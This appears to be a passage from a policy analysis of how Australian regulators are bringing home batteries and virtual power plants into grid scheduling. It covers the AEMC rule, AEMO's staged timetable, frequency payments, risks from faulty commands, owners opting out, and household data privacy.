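Voluntary scheduling deals with the forecast error directly. Under the AEMC's rule, which it made on 19 December 2024, a retailer can group batteries and other small devices and have AEMO treat them as one. The arrangement, called dispatch mode, works as follows:

1. The retailer submits bids stating how much the group will supply or consume at each price.
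2. AEMO includes these bids with those of power stations and large batteries when it decides who will run.
3. AEMO sends the group a single target.
4. The retailer meets the target with whichever homes it chooses. No individual home has to follow it.

In the earlier example, this would let AEMO use 300 MW of batteries instead of receiving 600 MW unexpectedly. A retailer that joins could use a tariff to persuade its customers rather than take control of their batteries, but it would then have to predict their response well enough to meet the target.

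The rule also lets a company make its group of batteries inactive, which means the group still submits bids but doesn't have to follow targets as an active group does. The company can also withdraw the group from scheduling for up to 18 months, which would suit a company that wants to take part only in summer. These options make joining less risky, but AEMO has to forecast the batteries again whenever a company uses one.

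The AEMC expected dispatch mode to bring a net benefit of about $800 million, ranging from $489 million if few companies joined to $1,136 million if many did. The setup cost was about $34 million, excluding the companies' own costs. However, the AEMC expected most price-responsive devices to stay outside dispatch mode, and thought the first participants would probably be groups of mid-sized batteries of about 4.9 MW rather than households.

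Since most of the benefit goes to consumers in general, the AEMC added payments for companies that join in the first five years, capped at $50 million in total. AEMO would award the payments by tender.

### The delay to full scheduling

Dispatch mode was due to start on 23 May 2027. AEMO stopped work on it in April 2026 and in August asked the AEMC for a later date. AEMO's *IPRR staged implementation approach* (2026) blames the complexity of the system and the number of other reforms that it and the companies have to carry out at the same time. It proposes three stages:

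| Stage | Planned start | Participants and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mid to late 2027 | A trial with selected small generators and batteries, using existing systems |
| 2 | Mid to late 2028 | A larger trial with new systems for managing big portfolios, including household fleets |
| 3 | Between 1 July and 30 November 2029 | The full rule, with all its operating modes and the incentive payments |

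The legal start date remains May 2027 unless the AEMC agrees to change it. Most companies that replied to AEMO's consultation supported a staged approach. The Clean Energy Council (2026) supported it on the condition that the early stages are commercially viable and represent the range of batteries people own.

The proposed timetable makes that condition hard to meet. The payments were meant to help companies cover the costs of joining early, but they would begin only after both trials. AEMO says it is looking for other funding. Large household fleets would mostly have to wait until 2028, so AEMO would keep forecasting most home batteries from the outside for at least two more years. If the number of subsidised batteries kept growing by 40,000 a month, it would pass a million before the end of 2027.

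Delay also has an advantage. A faulty system would do much less damage if it sent wrong targets to a few small batteries in a trial than if it controlled household fleets across the country from its first day.

### What happens when a fleet misses its target

A scheduled fleet can help AEMO only if it roughly follows its target. The original rule would have let AEMO cap the output or consumption of a fleet that kept departing from its target. In May 2026 the AEMC replaced the cap with a power to tell such a fleet to follow a particular pattern of output and consumption as far as practicable (*Small changes to Integrating Price-Responsive Resources rule*, AEMC, 2026). This power is stronger because AEMO can also use it when a fleet supplies too little, which a cap can't correct. It starts with dispatch mode, so any delay to dispatch mode would postpone it too.

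Australia uses frequency performance payments to reward equipment that helps keep the grid's frequency steady and to charge equipment that disturbs it. Under the 2024 rule, AEMO would calculate a separate payment or charge for each scheduled fleet above 5 MW. AEMO's *Accounting for Voluntary Scheduled Resources in the Frequency Performance Payments residual* (2026) proposes a more lenient approach that would pool these fleets with other small equipment.

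Part of the reason is technical. An inactive fleet's target for the next five minutes is its output at the end of the last five. If an inactive fleet is discharging at 20 MW and then stops, it appears to have missed its target by 20 MW, although it had no commitment to keep discharging. AEMO could limit its assessments to active fleets, but its systems would then have to track every change of mode, and AEMO thinks the cost would exceed the benefit.

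Pooling removes a charge that might discourage companies from joining. It also weakens the incentive to be accurate, because a fleet that disturbs the frequency shares the cost with the rest of the pool. That may be acceptable while scheduled fleets are small, but with hundreds of megawatts of batteries following the same price, pooling would bring back part of the problem that scheduling is supposed to solve.

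### Switching equipment off in an emergency

Emergency switching gives the operator the most control, and in Australia it has mainly been applied to solar panels. On a mild, sunny day, rooftop solar can meet so much of the demand that too little is left for the large generators that keep the grid stable. Since September 2020, South Australia has required new rooftop systems to have equipment that lets the authorities disconnect them remotely, and the authorities first did so in March 2021.

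The AEMC is reviewing the rules for periods of very low demand across the eastern grid. According to Allens' *National electricity and gas rules update* (2026), it published a consultation paper on 9 July 2026 about requests from its Reliability Panel and the Clean Energy Council. The requests concern the framework for such periods and the lowest price the wholesale market allows. The draft decision was due on 3 December.

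Home batteries could reduce the need for emergency switching, depending on when they charge. Suppose a home's panels produce 6 kW more than it uses from 8 a.m. onwards, and the battery stores all of it. A 23 kWh battery is then full just before noon, and all 6 kW flows to the grid while the sun is strongest. If 200,000 such batteries fill up within the same hour, exports rise by 1,200 MW. Charging at 3 kW would take until about 3:40 p.m. and halve exports throughout the middle of the day.

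That requires only a different setting in the battery, not an emergency command. But an owner worried about a cloudy afternoon has good reason to fill the battery as early as possible, and so would need a small reward for waiting, such as a better price for power exported in the morning.

### More than 7,000 batteries in a heatwave

Virtual power plants have begun to help meet peak demand. More than 7,000 home batteries did so together during a heatwave at the start of December 2026, the largest such operation so far, according to Parkinson (2026) in *More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak*. Two years earlier, a company in Western Australia twice used a fleet of 2,500 homes with 27 MWh of storage during heatwave warnings, pv magazine Australia reported in *Plico virtual power plant activates 2,500 home batteries to counter WA heatwave* (2024).

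At 5 kW each, 7,000 batteries would supply 35 MW. The operation added less than that to the grid, since many of the batteries would have been powering their own homes anyway. If each home was using 2 kW from its battery before the company intervened, the operation added 3 kW per home, or 21 MW.

*Record renewables output and batteries protect grid* (Hannam, 2026) reports that the heatwave brought record demand, but that strong sun and wind also produced record renewable output. The event shows that a company can direct 7,000 separately owned batteries when the grid is under stress, although these are only about 1 per cent of the subsidised batteries. It is weak evidence that the batteries prevented a shortage.

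AEMO expects coordination to bring greater benefits in the long run. In its plan for the eastern grid, it found that more coordination of small devices could avoid up to $5 billion of extra spending on large-scale storage, according to AAP's *Battery bonanza reshaping grid transition game plan* (2026). The saving depends on many more owners agreeing to take part.

### One faulty command

Central control can cause the synchronisation it is meant to prevent. If the estimated 144,000 subsidised batteries in virtual power plants were all discharging at 5 kW and a faulty command switched them all to charging at 5 kW, demand on the grid would rise by 1,440 MW. That is about as much load as data centres in Virginia dropped in July 2024.

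Australia's virtual power plants belong to several companies, so one mistake would normally affect only some of them. This protection is weaker if the companies rent the same control software or use the same manufacturer's servers. A regulator that looked only at the size of each company's fleet would miss this shared software or these shared servers.

A platform that stops working can also make all its devices change output at once. Batteries that lose contact need a fallback rule, and a low export limit seems safest for local wires. But if 144,000 batteries exporting 5 kW all dropped to 1.5 kW, the grid would lose 504 MW. A random delay like the one in British car chargers would give the operator time to respond, if the local wires could carry the power for those extra minutes.

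Public IT systems sometimes fail for long periods. The registry installers use to claim the battery subsidy had an incident that affected access from 30 June to 7 July 2026 and created duplicate certificates, according to the Clean Energy Regulator. The grid was unaffected because batteries don't need the registry to operate. A similar fault in a platform that controls batteries would have more serious consequences.

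AEMO's staged approach partly addresses the risk, because trials can expose faults while fleets are small. Under voluntary scheduling, AEMO sends each fleet a target and the company decides how to meet it, so no single computer directly controls every battery. A company whose software rejects impossible targets could stop a bad instruction before it reached any homes. The trials would be a good time to test this by deliberately sending faulty targets and cutting connections.

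### Owners who refuse or withdraw

Many home battery owners don't want a company to control their battery. A survey by the campaign group Rewiring Australia found that few had joined a virtual power plant, and that others were put off because they worried about losing control and lacked trust (reported by Hannam, 2026, in *Home battery owners need more flexibility to break resistance to VPPs*). The Alberta drivers who rarely overrode managed charging were volunteers, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how these owners would respond.

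The AEMC replies that its scheduling rule places duties on the retailer and none on the household. A retailer can leave part of each battery for the owner, let people opt out on particular days and still meet its target with the other homes. The retailer gives up little by doing this if owners decide independently. With 7,000 homes and a 10 per cent chance that each opts out, about 700 will opt out, and the number will be within 50 of that about 95 per cent of the time. The retailer can promise 31 MW instead of 35 MW and be fairly sure of delivering it.

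In a heatwave, though, owners may not decide independently. If the news warns of blackouts, many will want to keep their batteries full for their own homes. If 40 per cent opt out, the fleet could supply only 21 MW, 10 MW less than AEMO was relying on. AEMO says customer overrides, communication delays and differences between devices limit how closely household fleets can follow instructions.

Making participation compulsory would bring more batteries under control, but people might buy fewer of them or disconnect them from the internet. Paying owners for each evening their battery is used, and guaranteeing that a minimum charge is left in it, would address the fear of losing control more directly. The company would also know in advance how much energy it could count on.

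### What the data reveal

A record of a battery's charging and discharging can show when people wake up, go out and go on holiday. A scheme that takes more control of batteries doesn't always need more personal data. Under voluntary scheduling, AEMO needs to know only what a fleet does in total, although the retailer may hold detailed records for each home. Export limits leave the owner with more freedom, but to set an informed limit, the network company needs data about individual connections so that it knows which households on a feeder intend to export.

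The feeder example suggests a way to collect less data. The network company needs each home's planned export for the next period, but not the state of its battery or the reason for the plan. It could delete the plan after the period and keep only the total for the feeder.

AEMO has also asked the AEMC to let it publish real-time measurements from scheduled fleets, which would help other companies forecast the market. It would be sensible to set a minimum number of homes for a fleet's data to be published, because a family leaving on holiday might be visible in the total for ten homes, while the total for 7,000 reveals almost nothing about any one household.
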